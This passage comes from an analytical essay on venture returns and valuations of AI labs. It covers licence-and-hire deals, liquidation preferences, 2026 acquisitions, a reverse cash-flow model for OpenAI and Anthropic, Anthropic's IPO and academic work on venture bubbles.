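Inflection's investors did less well than the table suggests. According to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*, Microsoft paid $620 million for the right to sell access to Inflection's model and $33 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The total of $653 million is about $9 million for each of the 70 employees, close to Levine's guess. But Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* reports that investors got back 1.5 times their money on a $225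 million round and 1.1 times on a $1.3 billion round. Those returns would total $1.77 billion, almost three times what Microsoft paid.

Part of the difference was the investors' own money. Inflection had raised the $1.3 billion only nine months earlier, and it planned to add cash it still held to Microsoft's payment, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A lab that has already spent its money on computing has no cash to add. Inflection also asked its cloud supplier, CoreWeave, for a partial refund, the South China Morning Post reported.

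The rest of the return was on paper, as Silicon UK's figures include the value of the shares that investors kept in what remained of Inflection, which had given up its consumer chatbot to sell services to businesses. According to an internal document seen by Fast Company, the cash for buying back shares was $380 million. That would cover the $338 million needed for the 1.5-times return on the first round, but it is only a quarter of all the money Inflection had raised. It is unclear how much cash the second-round investors received.

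Adept's co-founders didn't want their investors to lose money and used Amazon's payment to repay them, according to people briefed on the deal who are cited in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024). Adept received about $25 million and kept about a third of its employees. Albergotti thinks the investors were still unhappy, because "they need big returns, not refunds." A refund doesn't cover a fund's losses on other companies.

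Character.AI's investors did best, but their case is hard to generalise from because the company had two advantages that few neolabs have. Its chatbot service had millions of users, and one of its founders, Noam Shazeer, had co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, while at Google.

### What became of a whole cohort

These three startups are a sample skewed toward good outcomes, because each found a buyer for its team. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) reports on a group chosen in advance. The firm's analysts listed 14 leading generative AI startups in early 2024 and checked on them in February 2026.

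OpenAI and Anthropic, already ahead in 2024, had reached valuations in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Nine of the 14 startups had stalled, judging by the change in their valuations. Three of the ten best-funded had gone bankrupt, lost their core team to a larger company or shrunk to very little. Of these, only Stability AI, which makes image generators, seemed to be recovering. Most of the other startups had raised no money since, or had changed strategy because they couldn't keep up with the leading model developers.

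S&P Global calls valuation growth a crude measure and doesn't treat a stall as failure. A stalled company may still have customers and cash. But its investors have usually received nothing, and the company may keep spending their money for years before anyone makes an offer. The review doesn't report investors' returns, so it can't be used to calculate an average recovery rate. It does suggest that investors don't normally get their money back quickly when a leading startup falls behind.

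### How a sale divides the money

A liquidation preference is preferred shareholders' right to get their money back first when a company is sold. Suppose investors pay $1 billion for 20% of a lab's shares, valuing the lab at $5 billion including the new money. Founders and staff own the other 80%. Under the most common terms, the investors can take the larger of their original $1 billion or 20% of the sale price.

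| Sale price | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive | Investors' share without the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | $80 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $200 million |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $400 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

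The lab can lose 80% of its headline value before these investors lose any money. If it sells for less than $1 billion, they receive all the proceeds and still make a loss. How they share that loss depends on the order in which they are repaid. For example, if early investors supplied $200 million and later ones $800 million, and the lab sells for $400 million, each group recovers 40% of its money when they rank equally. If the later investors rank first, they receive the whole $400 million and the early ones get nothing.

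Because of the preference, the researchers a buyer wants to employ receive nothing for their shares in a $400 million sale, so the buyer has to offer them something else. If the buyer will spend $1 billion in total and the team wants $700 million in pay and new shares, only $300 million is left for the investors, however strong their rights are.

### Why a licence-and-hire deal can bypass the preference

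A liquidation preference normally applies only when a company is sold or wound up. NVCA's model charter for American startups also treats an exclusive licence to substantially all of a company's assets as a sale. Microsoft's licence from Inflection was non-exclusive, and Adept's ownership didn't change. In deals like these, the fee goes to the company, and its board decides whether to pass it on to shareholders or spend it on a new plan.

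Investors still have some power. They often sit on the board, and the company may have legal claims against a competitor that hires its whole team, which is presumably why Microsoft paid $33 million for the waiver. But other founders may avoid a venture firm that fights founders it has backed, which is why Albergotti expected Adept's investors to keep quiet.

The buyers had their own reasons to avoid an acquisition. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported that Microsoft didn't want the Inflection deal to be seen as one. In *Microsoft’s Brazen AI Inflection* (om.co, 2024), the technology writer Om Malik called the licence fee a way around Washington's growing hostility to big technology companies buying startups, and predicted that such deals would become very common.

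Albergotti gives a simpler explanation of Amazon's interest in Adept. Adept had people, models and a business selling to companies, but Amazon wanted only the people, because the models would soon be out of date and Amazon planned to build much larger ones. If he is right, a failed lab's technology adds little to the minimum investors can expect to recover, which depends almost entirely on people who are free to leave.

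### The sales of 2026

Buyers were more willing to purchase whole companies in 2026. Hornstein wrote in *Oura, World Labs Show Divergence in VC Exits* that it was turning out to be a great year for venture exits, provided they were acquisitions. Her main example was World Labs, the world-model developer co-founded by Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li.

The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in AMD shares, and the deal had closed by mid-November, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Oreskovic's *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that World Labs was two years old and had raised roughly $1 billion. The price was about eight times that amount, but the investors owned only part of the company. If they held 30%, they received AMD shares worth about $2.5 billion, or 2.5 times their money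 on average. At 20% the multiple would be 1.6, and at 40% it would be 3.3. Their final return also depends on AMD's share price when they sell.

This was a good result, but it is weak evidence of the minimum investors can expect to recover, because World Labs hadn't failed. It had a product, Marble, for generating 3D worlds, and AMD wanted its models as well as its staff. Li became AMD's chief scientist, and her team will continue its research while helping AMD's engineers design future chips and software. AMD also knew what it was buying, because the two companies had worked together since 2025, according to World Labs (2026), and AMD was already a shareholder, as its article *Investing in World Labs* explains. A lab without such a partner might attract a much lower offer.

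A sale of this size would earn little for investors who paid a higher price at the start. If Ineffable Intelligence sold for $8.2 billion and its investors had kept 80% of their original stake, those who paid the headline price would get back 1.3 times their money.

SAP's purchase of Prior Labs, the German developer of models for data in tables, has also closed. SAP completed it in July 2026 after regulators approved it, according to Stan (2026) in *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots*. SAP plans to invest more than €1 billion in the lab over four years. That figure isn't the purchase price, and much of it may pay for future research and computing, so it doesn't show what Prior Labs' investors earned.

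The sale of an AI company may not be final even after the deal closes. Meta bought Manus, which makes AI agents, for $2 billion, but by June 2026 the original owners reportedly wanted to buy it back (*Original Owners Reportedly Seek to Buy Back Manus From Meta*, Mergers & Acquisitions, 2026).

### How the floor can give way

If researchers leave one at a time, nobody has to pay the investors. Meta and OpenAI hired much of Thinking Machines' founding team this way. At Inflection and Adept, where investors got refunds, the founders left with their teams and had reason to stay on good terms with their backers, since they might want to raise money again. Inflection also had an unusually close connection to its buyer, Microsoft. Its co-founder Reid Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in both Inflection and Adept. Founders who have quarrelled with each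 other or with their investors may not try as hard to get the investors refunded.

Only a handful of companies can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a research team. Investors can most rely on recovering money when one lab fails in a strong market and several of these companies compete for its staff. If confidence in AI fell, many labs would need a buyer at the same time, and the buyers would probably be cutting their own spending.

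The total value of the talent is limited too. Leonis estimates that a few thousand people can lead a training run near the frontier. If there are 3,000 and each is worth $10 million, together they are worth $30 billion, less than a third of the $94.3 billion that investors have put into the labs on Leonis's list. Many of these people already work for the likely buyers. Neolabs employ other valuable people, but the price per person would presumably fall in a downturn.

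Regulators could further reduce what investors recover. The US Federal Trade Commission sent Amazon questions about its deal with Adept and looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection. If regulators treated such deals as mergers, a large company might find it safer to recruit individuals and pay the startup nothing. The AMD and SAP deals show that an ordinary acquisition can still win approval, but neither buyer is a leading developer of AI models, so Google or Microsoft might face a longer review.

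Investors can lose most of their money even if a liquidation preference entitles them to be paid before ordinary shareholders. Suppose a lab raises $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation, fails, and sells for $400 million. With the preference, the investors take the full $400 million and recover 40 cents on the dollar, while someone who had bought an employee's ordinary shares at the same valuation gets nothing. Without it, the proceeds would be split by ownership, and the investors' 10% stake would return only 4 cents on the dollar.

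Even if every failed lab repaid its investors in full, the highest prices wouldn't be justified. With a trillion-dollar exit and 50% retention, the chance of success that Ineffable's investors need to triple their money on average would fall from 3.1% to 2.1%. For Safe Superintelligence, it would fall from 19% to 14%, so investors would still need to believe that the company has about a one-in-seven chance of becoming worth a trillion dollars.

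### Selling shares before an exit

An investor can recover money before the company is sold or listed on a stock market by selling existing shares to another investor, which is called a secondary sale. The company receives nothing from the sale. Startups often have the right to block such sales or to buy the shares first, so the seller usually needs the company's cooperation.

Rising valuations make this attractive. In the earlier example, a fund put $60 million into Flapping Airplanes' seed round, and its shares were worth $200 million on paper after the October round. If it could sell 30% of them at that price, it would recover its investment and keep shares worth $140 million, and the lab could then fail completely without the fund losing any of its original money. The investors who bought Ineffable's cheap $11 million tranche would need to sell less than 2% of their shares at the headline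 price to get their money back.

Investors who bought at the headline price need the share price to rise further before they can recover their full cost by selling part of their stake. In August 2026, when existing Thinking Machines shares traded at a valuation of about $13.5 billion, an investor from the $12 billion round could have sold at a gain of about 13%, if there were enough buyers.

Secondary sales are least useful to investors in a lab that is visibly failing, because few people will want its shares. Early investors who sell while others are still optimistic pass the risk to the buyers and can profit even if the lab never earns any money.

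## Whether the valuations track fundamentals

A lab's valuation is right if it matches the cash the lab is likely to earn for its owners, based on the available evidence. Early investors can profit from a rising share price even if the lab never earns money, so their gains don't show that the valuation was right.

Valuations could track fundamentals in three senses. Better labs could have higher valuations. A lab's valuation could rise after good results and fall after bad ones. Or valuations could be right on average, so that someone who bought a stake in every lab would earn a reasonable return. Any one of these can be true without the others.

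| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worth | $1 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Prices that rank the labs correctly | $10 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion |
| Prices that are right on average | $6 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The prices in the second row rank the labs correctly but are ten times too high. The prices in the third row rank them in reverse order, but their total equals the three labs' combined worth. Prices in either row could also change correctly with news, for instance by doubling when an experiment doubles a lab's prospects.

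Comparing revenue across companies tests whether valuations rank the labs correctly, and following one company over time tests whether its valuation responds to evidence. It is hardest to check whether valuations are right on average, because that depends on what the labs eventually earn.

### Price and revenue across companies

In the report Sina Tech carried, Leonis objects to Mistral and Skild having the same valuation. Investors valued each company at $14 billion, which is 35 times revenue for Mistral and 467 times for Skild. Leonis argues that Mistral's valuation increasingly rests on its sales, while Skild's still rests mainly on what its technology might do.

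If the two companies' sales were equally profitable, Skild's revenue would have to catch up with Mistral's to justify the same valuation. To catch up within five years, Skild would have to multiply its revenue each year by 1.68 times Mistral's multiple. If Mistral doubled its revenue annually, Skild would have to multiply its own by almost 3.4.

That is a demanding assumption, but the comparison is less damning than it looks. Leonis used annual recurring revenue for Mistral, which scales up current contracts to a full year, and plain revenue for Skild. The first measure is usually higher for a growing company. Investors also set the two prices in different rounds, Mistral's in September 2025 and Skild's in January 2026.

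Newer figures narrow the gap between Skild's and Mistral's revenue multiples. Skild reported run-rate revenue of $100 million ten months after its launch (Popa, 2026, *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*). Its valuation was still $14 billion in August, when it had hundreds of robots working in factories (Tutova, 2026, *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*). Mistral announced a €3 billion round in September at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion, or about $24 billion at $1.15 to the euro (*Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). Sacra estimates Mistral's revenue at about $400 million a year (*$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*). On these numbers, Mistral's valuation is 60 times its revenue and Skild's is 140 times. Skild's multiple is still higher, but by a factor of a little over two instead of thirteen. The factor would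 be larger if Mistral's revenue has grown since Sacra's estimate.

In October 2026, Modal, which rents out computing power for AI and isn't a lab, raised money at a valuation of $15.75 billion with a revenue run rate above $1 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*). That same month, the robotics lab Physical Intelligence was in talks at a higher valuation, about $20 billion, without any revenue, according to Dina (2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

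| Company | Valuation | Yearly revenue or run rate | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | 22 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| Thinking Machines, in talks | about $45 billion | above $100 million | below 450 |
| Mistral, September 2026 | about $24 billion | about $400 million | 60 |
| Physical Intelligence, in talks | about $20 billion | none | – |
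| Modal, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | above $1 billion | below 16 |
| Skild, September 2026 | $14 billion | $100 million | 140 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have by far the most revenue and the highest valuations. Almost any pricing method would rank them first, because each earns at least sixty times as much as Mistral. Among the other companies, the ranking by valuation doesn't match the ranking by revenue. Investors value Safe Superintelligence and Project Prometheus, which sell nothing, above Mistral, and may soon value Physical Intelligence above Modal.

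An investment made at a high ratio can still turn out to be a bargain. *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) uses OpenAI as an example of a price that may have run too far ahead of results. Share sales valued the company at roughly $80 billion in January 2024, when it was only beginning to develop ways to earn money. By March 2026, its valuation was more than ten times as high, and its revenue was about $2 billion a month. Fang and colleagues suggest judging such prices by the fraction of a company's AI capability that it has turned into business results. But investors in a neolab have to guess its total capability.

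Revenue is therefore a partial test of valuations at best. The ranking by valuation matches revenue at the very top but only loosely below it, and the test excludes the 103 labs in the Leonis count that disclose no revenue.

### Whether prices move with the evidence

Anthropic's valuation has followed its revenue quite closely. Peterson lists the run rates the company announced with its last three large private rounds, and the final row below adds the stock-market listing.

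| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | above $5 billion | below 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | above $47 billion | below 21 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

The valuation grew about eightfold over fourteen months while revenue grew almost fourteenfold, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue. That makes sense, because a company with $68 billion in annual revenue has less room to multiply its sales than one with $5 billion.

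The neolabs' valuations have followed their progress much less closely. Thinking Machines sought a higher valuation before it had its own models and paying customers than it did afterward. Investors were reportedly discussing a fivefold increase in Mirendil's valuation a month before it published its main result. They may have been responding to private tests, but outsiders can't confirm that, whereas they can compare Anthropic's valuation with its sales.

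### What OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn

A valuation can track revenue perfectly and still be too high. To test whether it is, Peterson uses a reverse cash-flow model, which starts from the valuation and calculates the revenue needed to justify it. An ordinary model works in the other direction, forecasting a company's cash flow and calculating a price from it.

The model adds up two amounts. One is the cash the company produces over the next ten years, and the other is all the cash it produces after that. It discounts both, because money that arrives later is worth less today:

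λP = Σ [R₀ × (R_T ÷ R₀)^(t/T) × m_t ÷ (1 + r)^t] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]

The sum runs over every year t from 1 to T. The table defines the symbols and gives their values in Peterson's main case, which he calls the reference case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Announced post-money valuation | $852 billion for OpenAI, $965 billion for Anthropic |
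| λ | Part of the valuation that the business itself has to justify | 1 |
| R₀ | Yearly revenue at the start | $24 billion and $47 billion |
| R_T | Yearly revenue in the final year, which the model solves for | – |
| T | Number of years | 10 |
| m_t | Cash left from each dollar of revenue after all costs, taxes and investment | Rises evenly from −10% to 25% |
| r | Discount rate, the yearly return investors require | 15% |
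| g | Yearly growth after the final year | 2% |
| q | Weight on the cash that arrives after the final year | 1 |

Only the valuations and the starting revenues come from company announcements. Peterson assumes the rest.

By the equation, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.321 trillion in year ten to justify its $852 billion valuation. Revenue would have to grow 49% a year to get there.

| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash produced | Value today |
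|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 billion | −6.5% | −$2.3 billion | −$2 billion |
| 5 | $178 billion | 7.5% | $13 billion | $7 billion |
| 8 | $593 billion | 18% | $107 billion | $35 billion |
| 10 | $1,321 billion | 25% | $330 billion | $82 billion |
| All ten years together | – | – | – | $211 billion |
| Everything after year 10 | – | – | – | $641 billion |

Three-quarters of OpenAI's valuation comes from cash that would arrive more than ten years from now. To justify it, OpenAI would have to become and remain one of the largest companies in history by revenue.

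Anthropic needs $1.469 trillion, so it and OpenAI together need $2.79 trillion. At a 10% discount rate and a 40% final margin, the combined figure falls to $733 billion, and annual growth of 31% for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic would be enough.

| Assumptions | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion | $2.79 trillion |
| 40% final margin | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
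| 10% discount rate | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| Both changes | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |
| No positive cash flow until year 7 | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion | $3.07 trillion |
| Half weight on cash after year 10 | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion | $4.56 trillion |

### Why the discount rate matters most

Lowering the discount rate from 15% to 10% cuts the required revenue by more than half because it raises the value of distant cash in two ways. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 25 cents today at 15% and 39 cents at 10%. The lower rate also raises the year-ten value of the endless stream of cash that follows, from 7.8 times that year's cash to 12.75 times. Together, these effects raise today's value of that stream from $1.94 to $4.92 for each dollar of cash in year ten.

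The right rate depends on how risky the business is. A venture fund that wants to triple its money in ten years needs to earn 12% a year, which is between Peterson's two values. A large, profitable company with steady customers could justify a lower rate. Much of the disagreement over whether OpenAI is worth $852 billion is therefore about risk. Better revenue data would settle only part of it, because doubling the starting revenue changes the reference result by just 2% to 3%.

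The assumed margins are easier to compare with those of real companies. On a rough measure of cash flow, the software company ServiceNow kept 34.5% of its 2025 revenue and the consulting firm Accenture kept 15.6%. The optimistic case requires OpenAI and Anthropic to do better than a successful subscription business while they keep paying for new models. If they earn more of their revenue by doing work for customers, as Accenture does, the 25% in the reference case may also be too high.

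Peterson also compares the revenue the two companies would need with possible sizes of the AI market. If customers worldwide spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036, the companies would need 56% of it in the reference case and 15% in the optimistic one. If customers spent only $2 trillion, the reference case would be impossible because the companies would need 140% of it. These market sizes are assumptions too, and Peterson doesn't predict which is most likely.

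In the reference case, OpenAI produces a net $14.6 billion in its first five years, but a private company presentation, reported by the *Financial Times*, projected a deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Replacing the first five years with such losses raises OpenAI's required revenue to $1.63 trillion.

### What the model leaves open

The model shows what would have to happen for a price to be fair, but not how likely that is. It also follows a single path, whereas an investor pays for the average over many possible paths. An investor who thinks OpenAI has a small chance of growing far beyond $1.3 trillion in revenue could accept the price and still expect the company to fall short of that figure in most cases.

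Some of the valuation may not depend on selling AI models. It includes the company's cash, and ordinary shares are valued at the price of preferred ones, which tends to overstate the total. If the business had to justify only 75% of the valuation, the combined requirement would fall to about $2.07 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic might also earn royalties on new drugs, own part of the companies that use their models, or sell advertising. Peterson finds public signs of such plans but not enough detail to value them.

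Prices have also risen since the rounds he used. If OpenAI were worth $1.43 trillion and Anthropic $2 trillion, the combined requirement would be $5.37 trillion in the reference case and $1.41 trillion in the optimistic one. For Anthropic alone, at its offering price of $1.5 trillion, interpolating between his results gives a requirement of about $2.3 trillion in the reference case and $610 billion in the optimistic one.

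The equation doesn't work for a lab with no revenue, because it grows sales from the starting figure by a constant percentage, which leaves sales at zero. An analyst could replace the starting figure with an assumed launch date, but then the valuation would be the only observed number.

Calculating the revenue Ineffable Intelligence would need does little to settle whether its $5.1 billion valuation is justified, because the answer depends on its unknown chance of success. If the lab neither produces nor uses any cash until year ten, and then meets Peterson's reference assumptions, it would need revenue of about $9 billion that year, assuming success is certain. With a 10% chance of success and no value otherwise, it would need $93 billion if it succeeded. At 3% it would need $311 billion, and at 1% more than $900 billion. The 15% discount rate may already include some compensation for the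 risk of failure, so these figures also depend on how the analyst divides that risk between the discount rate and the chance of success.

### How much the outcomes will reveal

Outcomes will eventually provide evidence about whether prices were fair on average, though less than one might expect. Suppose 70 equally good labs succeed or fail independently, and their prices are fair if each has a 3% chance of success. If the true chance is 1%, the prices are three times too high. The table compares the two cases.

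| Number of successes | If the chance is 3% | If the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 49% |
| One | 26% | 35% |
| Two or more | 62% | 16% |

If no lab succeeds, the odds that the labs were overpriced rather than fairly priced rise about fourfold. If two or more succeed, those odds fall by about the same factor. This evidence is useful, but it takes a decade to collect and still wouldn't convince someone who started with a firm opinion. Real labs also share suppliers, methods and funding sources, so 70 of them provide less information than 70 independent trials.

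### What earlier venture booms did to prices

The outcomes of earlier booms are already known. In *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner asked whether startup prices rise simply because venture funds have more money to spend. They studied more than 4,000 venture investments made between 1987 and 1995, adjusting for the level of the stock market and for differences between companies such as age, stage, industry and location.

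When the money flowing into venture funds doubled, the valuations of new investments rose by between 7% and 21%. The effect was strongest in the states with the most venture activity, where more funds were competing for the same companies. But companies funded in the late 1980s, when valuations were higher, were only about as likely to go public or be sold at a good price as those funded in the early 1990s.

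This is direct evidence that venture prices can rise without any change in fundamentals, but the effect is small compared with neolab prices. An eightfold increase in funding is three doublings, which would raise prices by 23% to 77%. Ineffable's headline valuation is over 300 times that of the median American seed-stage company. Either the effect is much stronger when investors with a lot of money compete to fund a few famous researchers, or something besides the supply of money explains most of the difference. The study's data don't cover conditions nearly that extreme.

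In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed more than 12,000 American startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. Startups first funded in hot markets, when investors were funding many companies, were more likely to fail and less likely to go public. But the ones that did go public were worth more on their first day of trading, and had more patents and more citations to those patents. The pattern held for the most experienced venture firms too, so a rush of inexperienced investors can't fully explain it.

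Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors back riskier and more original ideas in hot markets, partly because plentiful money lowers financing risk. Neolabs fit that description well. Investors wouldn't be shown to have been foolish just by a high failure rate among neolabs, or by S&P Global's finding that nine of 14 leading AI startups had stalled.

The two studies together leave investors' returns uncertain. Suppose a startup funded in a quiet year has a 10% chance of reaching $1 billion, and one funded in a boom has an 8% chance of reaching $1.4 billion. The boom startup is worth more on average, $112 million compared with $100 million, but if investors paid 20% more for it, they earned less per dollar. A boom can therefore benefit society even if its investors do badly. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured what the successful startups were worth when they went public, not what investors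 earned on the whole group.

### Anthropic's first days on the stock market

A stock-market listing brings in buyers who have no earlier investment to protect, and lets sceptics bet against the price. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 was the first to test the valuation of a leading American AI lab in this way.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any listing (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, 2026). The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price, even though the wider market fell by more than 2%. They hovered around $86 the next day (Nolan, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, 2026) and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, the fourth day of trading (Faisal, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, 2026). One analyst called the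 fall "the real price discovery", while analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026).

Reports of Anthropic's total value seem to contradict one another. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $2.01 trillion at the opening price and $1.75 trillion at the first close. Faisal reports a value of $999.5 billion at the low of 24 November, when the share price was $75.61. That value is 43% below the one at the first close, although the share price had fallen only 22%.

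The reports use different numbers of shares. Dividing $2.01 trillion by $111.50 gives about 18 billion shares, while dividing $999.5 billion by $75.61 gives about 13.2 billion. The larger count includes employees' options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News. The smaller one probably leaves these out, and it may also omit other shares because Anthropic has two share classes.

| Moment | Share price | Value with 18 billion shares | Value with 13.2 billion shares |
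|---|---|---|---|
| Offering | $83.00 | $1.50 trillion | $1.10 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
| Low, 24 November | $75.61 | $1.36 trillion | $1.00 trillion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $1.48 trillion | $1.08 trillion |

The same difference explains a recent headline. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) covers the first four trading sessions. From the opening price to the low of 24 November, the loss was about $474 billion on the smaller share count. From the first close to the close on 24 November, it was about $200 billion on that count and $275 billion on the larger one. The larger count matches private valuations better, because they normally include employees' options.

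By that measure, public investors confirmed the last private price. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its May round and at $1.5 trillion in the offering. About $107 billion of the latter was new money, including, according to Faisal, a $26 billion private placement. If the company issued no other shares in between, a share bought in May had gained about 44% by the offering, and the fall on 24 November erased little of that gain.

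The test has limits. Only about 5% of the shares, 980 million, were on sale, and existing owners usually can't sell for the first few months after a listing, so a small group of buyers and sellers still sets the price of every share. A price that moves between $111.50 and $75.61 in four sessions also isn't a precise measure of long-term earnings. Peterson's calculation applies equally to public and private prices, and Anthropic still has to earn the revenue.

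### Why this says little about labs without products

Earlier calculations of the odds assumed that a successful lab could go public at $1 trillion. Anthropic's listing is somewhat encouraging for backers of neolabs because it showed that the stock market can absorb a listing of that size. But those calculations also depend on the probability of success, and another success for a company that was already far ahead barely changes that probability for a lab that has yet to sell anything.

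Public investors could also examine audited accounts and $17 billion in quarterly revenue, while investors in the neolabs Physical Intelligence and Safe Superintelligence have neither.

A few huge companies can make the whole field look fairly priced. Of the $1.68 trillion in value that Joshi and colleagues counted, labs other than the general-purpose giants account for only about $108 billion. Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% on 24 November, a loss of about $103 billion on the larger share count, which is nearly the combined value of those other labs. If those labs were all worthless, the total for the field would be only 6.8% too high. A value-weighted average therefore mostly measures OpenAI and Anthropic.

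The listing may have made it harder for the neolabs to succeed. Anthropic raised $107 billion, more than investors have put into all 119 labs in the Leonis count since 2024, and can spend it on the same chips and researchers. Before the listing, Radical Ventures had put the frontier labs' total funding at nearly $400 billion. Investors who treat Anthropic's share price as good news for every lab overlook that Anthropic also competes with them.

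### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Two Chinese model developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 are closer in size to the neolabs. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, sold shares at HK$116.20, and MiniMax, which makes chatbots and video generators, sold them at HK$165. Those prices valued each company at about $6.5 billion. On their first day of trading, Zhipu's shares rose 13%, which valued it at about $7.4 billion, and MiniMax's more than doubled, which valued it at about $13.5 billion.

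Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was about $44 million, and MiniMax's was about $31 million. After one day of trading, investors were paying roughly 170 times that revenue for Zhipu and more than 400 times for MiniMax. These multiples are in the same range as Skild's, though they would be lower on newer sales because both companies were growing quickly. Since public-market investors also pay such multiples, venture investors' habits and contract terms can't be the whole explanation.

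The listings also show how uncertain the ranking is. The offering prices valued the two companies equally, but a day later the market valued one at almost twice the other, although neither had announced anything that could explain the difference. Each had sold only about a tenth of its shares, so modest enthusiasm could move the price a lot. Both also had products and customers already, so public investors have yet to price a lab that has neither.

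### "Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?"

Wang and Chen (2026) try to determine whether AI is in a financial bubble in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. They split a price into the value that expected cash flows can justify and a remainder, the bubble, that lasts only as long as people expect to resell at a higher price. They measure the bubble as the natural logarithm of the ratio of price to estimated fundamental value, so zero means a fair price and 0.69 means a price twice the estimated fundamental value.

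Because any estimate of fundamental value can be wrong, they propose combining five kinds of evidence:

1. How much of a company's business really depends on AI.
2. What its cash flows could justify under several scenarios.
3. Whether its price is growing at an accelerating rate, as prices in past bubbles have.
4. Whether publicity and fundraising are growing faster than earnings.
5. Whether spending on chips and data centres is likely to pay for itself.

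Wang and Chen describe how to run tests that would place each part of the industry in one of four categories, from a "buildout" that cash flows can plausibly support to a "fragile bubble" that depends on new financing. They don't run the tests, so they base their verdict on existing research and company reports up to May 2026.

They conclude that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". The strongest evidence for the revolution comes from companies with large sales, such as Nvidia, which took in $81.6 billion in one quarter. They see bubble-like prices mainly in expensive private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centres. They also list this concentration of bubbles among the hypotheses that future work should test, so it is a reasonable judgement rather than a finding.

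A later crash wouldn't settle whether the valuations had tracked fundamentals. In a model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, shares in innovative companies can rise steeply and then fall even if investors are rational throughout, because widespread adoption turns the risk of one new technology into a risk for the whole economy. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied 40 cases in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares lost 40% or more within the next two years. Yet average returns after such rises weren't unusually low, because some of the other industries kept climbing. An investor who sold every fast-rising industry would have avoided the crashes without reliably earning more.

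The five tests work poorly for neolabs. Testing for accelerating price growth requires a long series of prices, and Flapping Airplanes has had only two. The cash-flow test has the same problem as Peterson's model, because the result depends almost entirely on a chance of success that nobody can measure.
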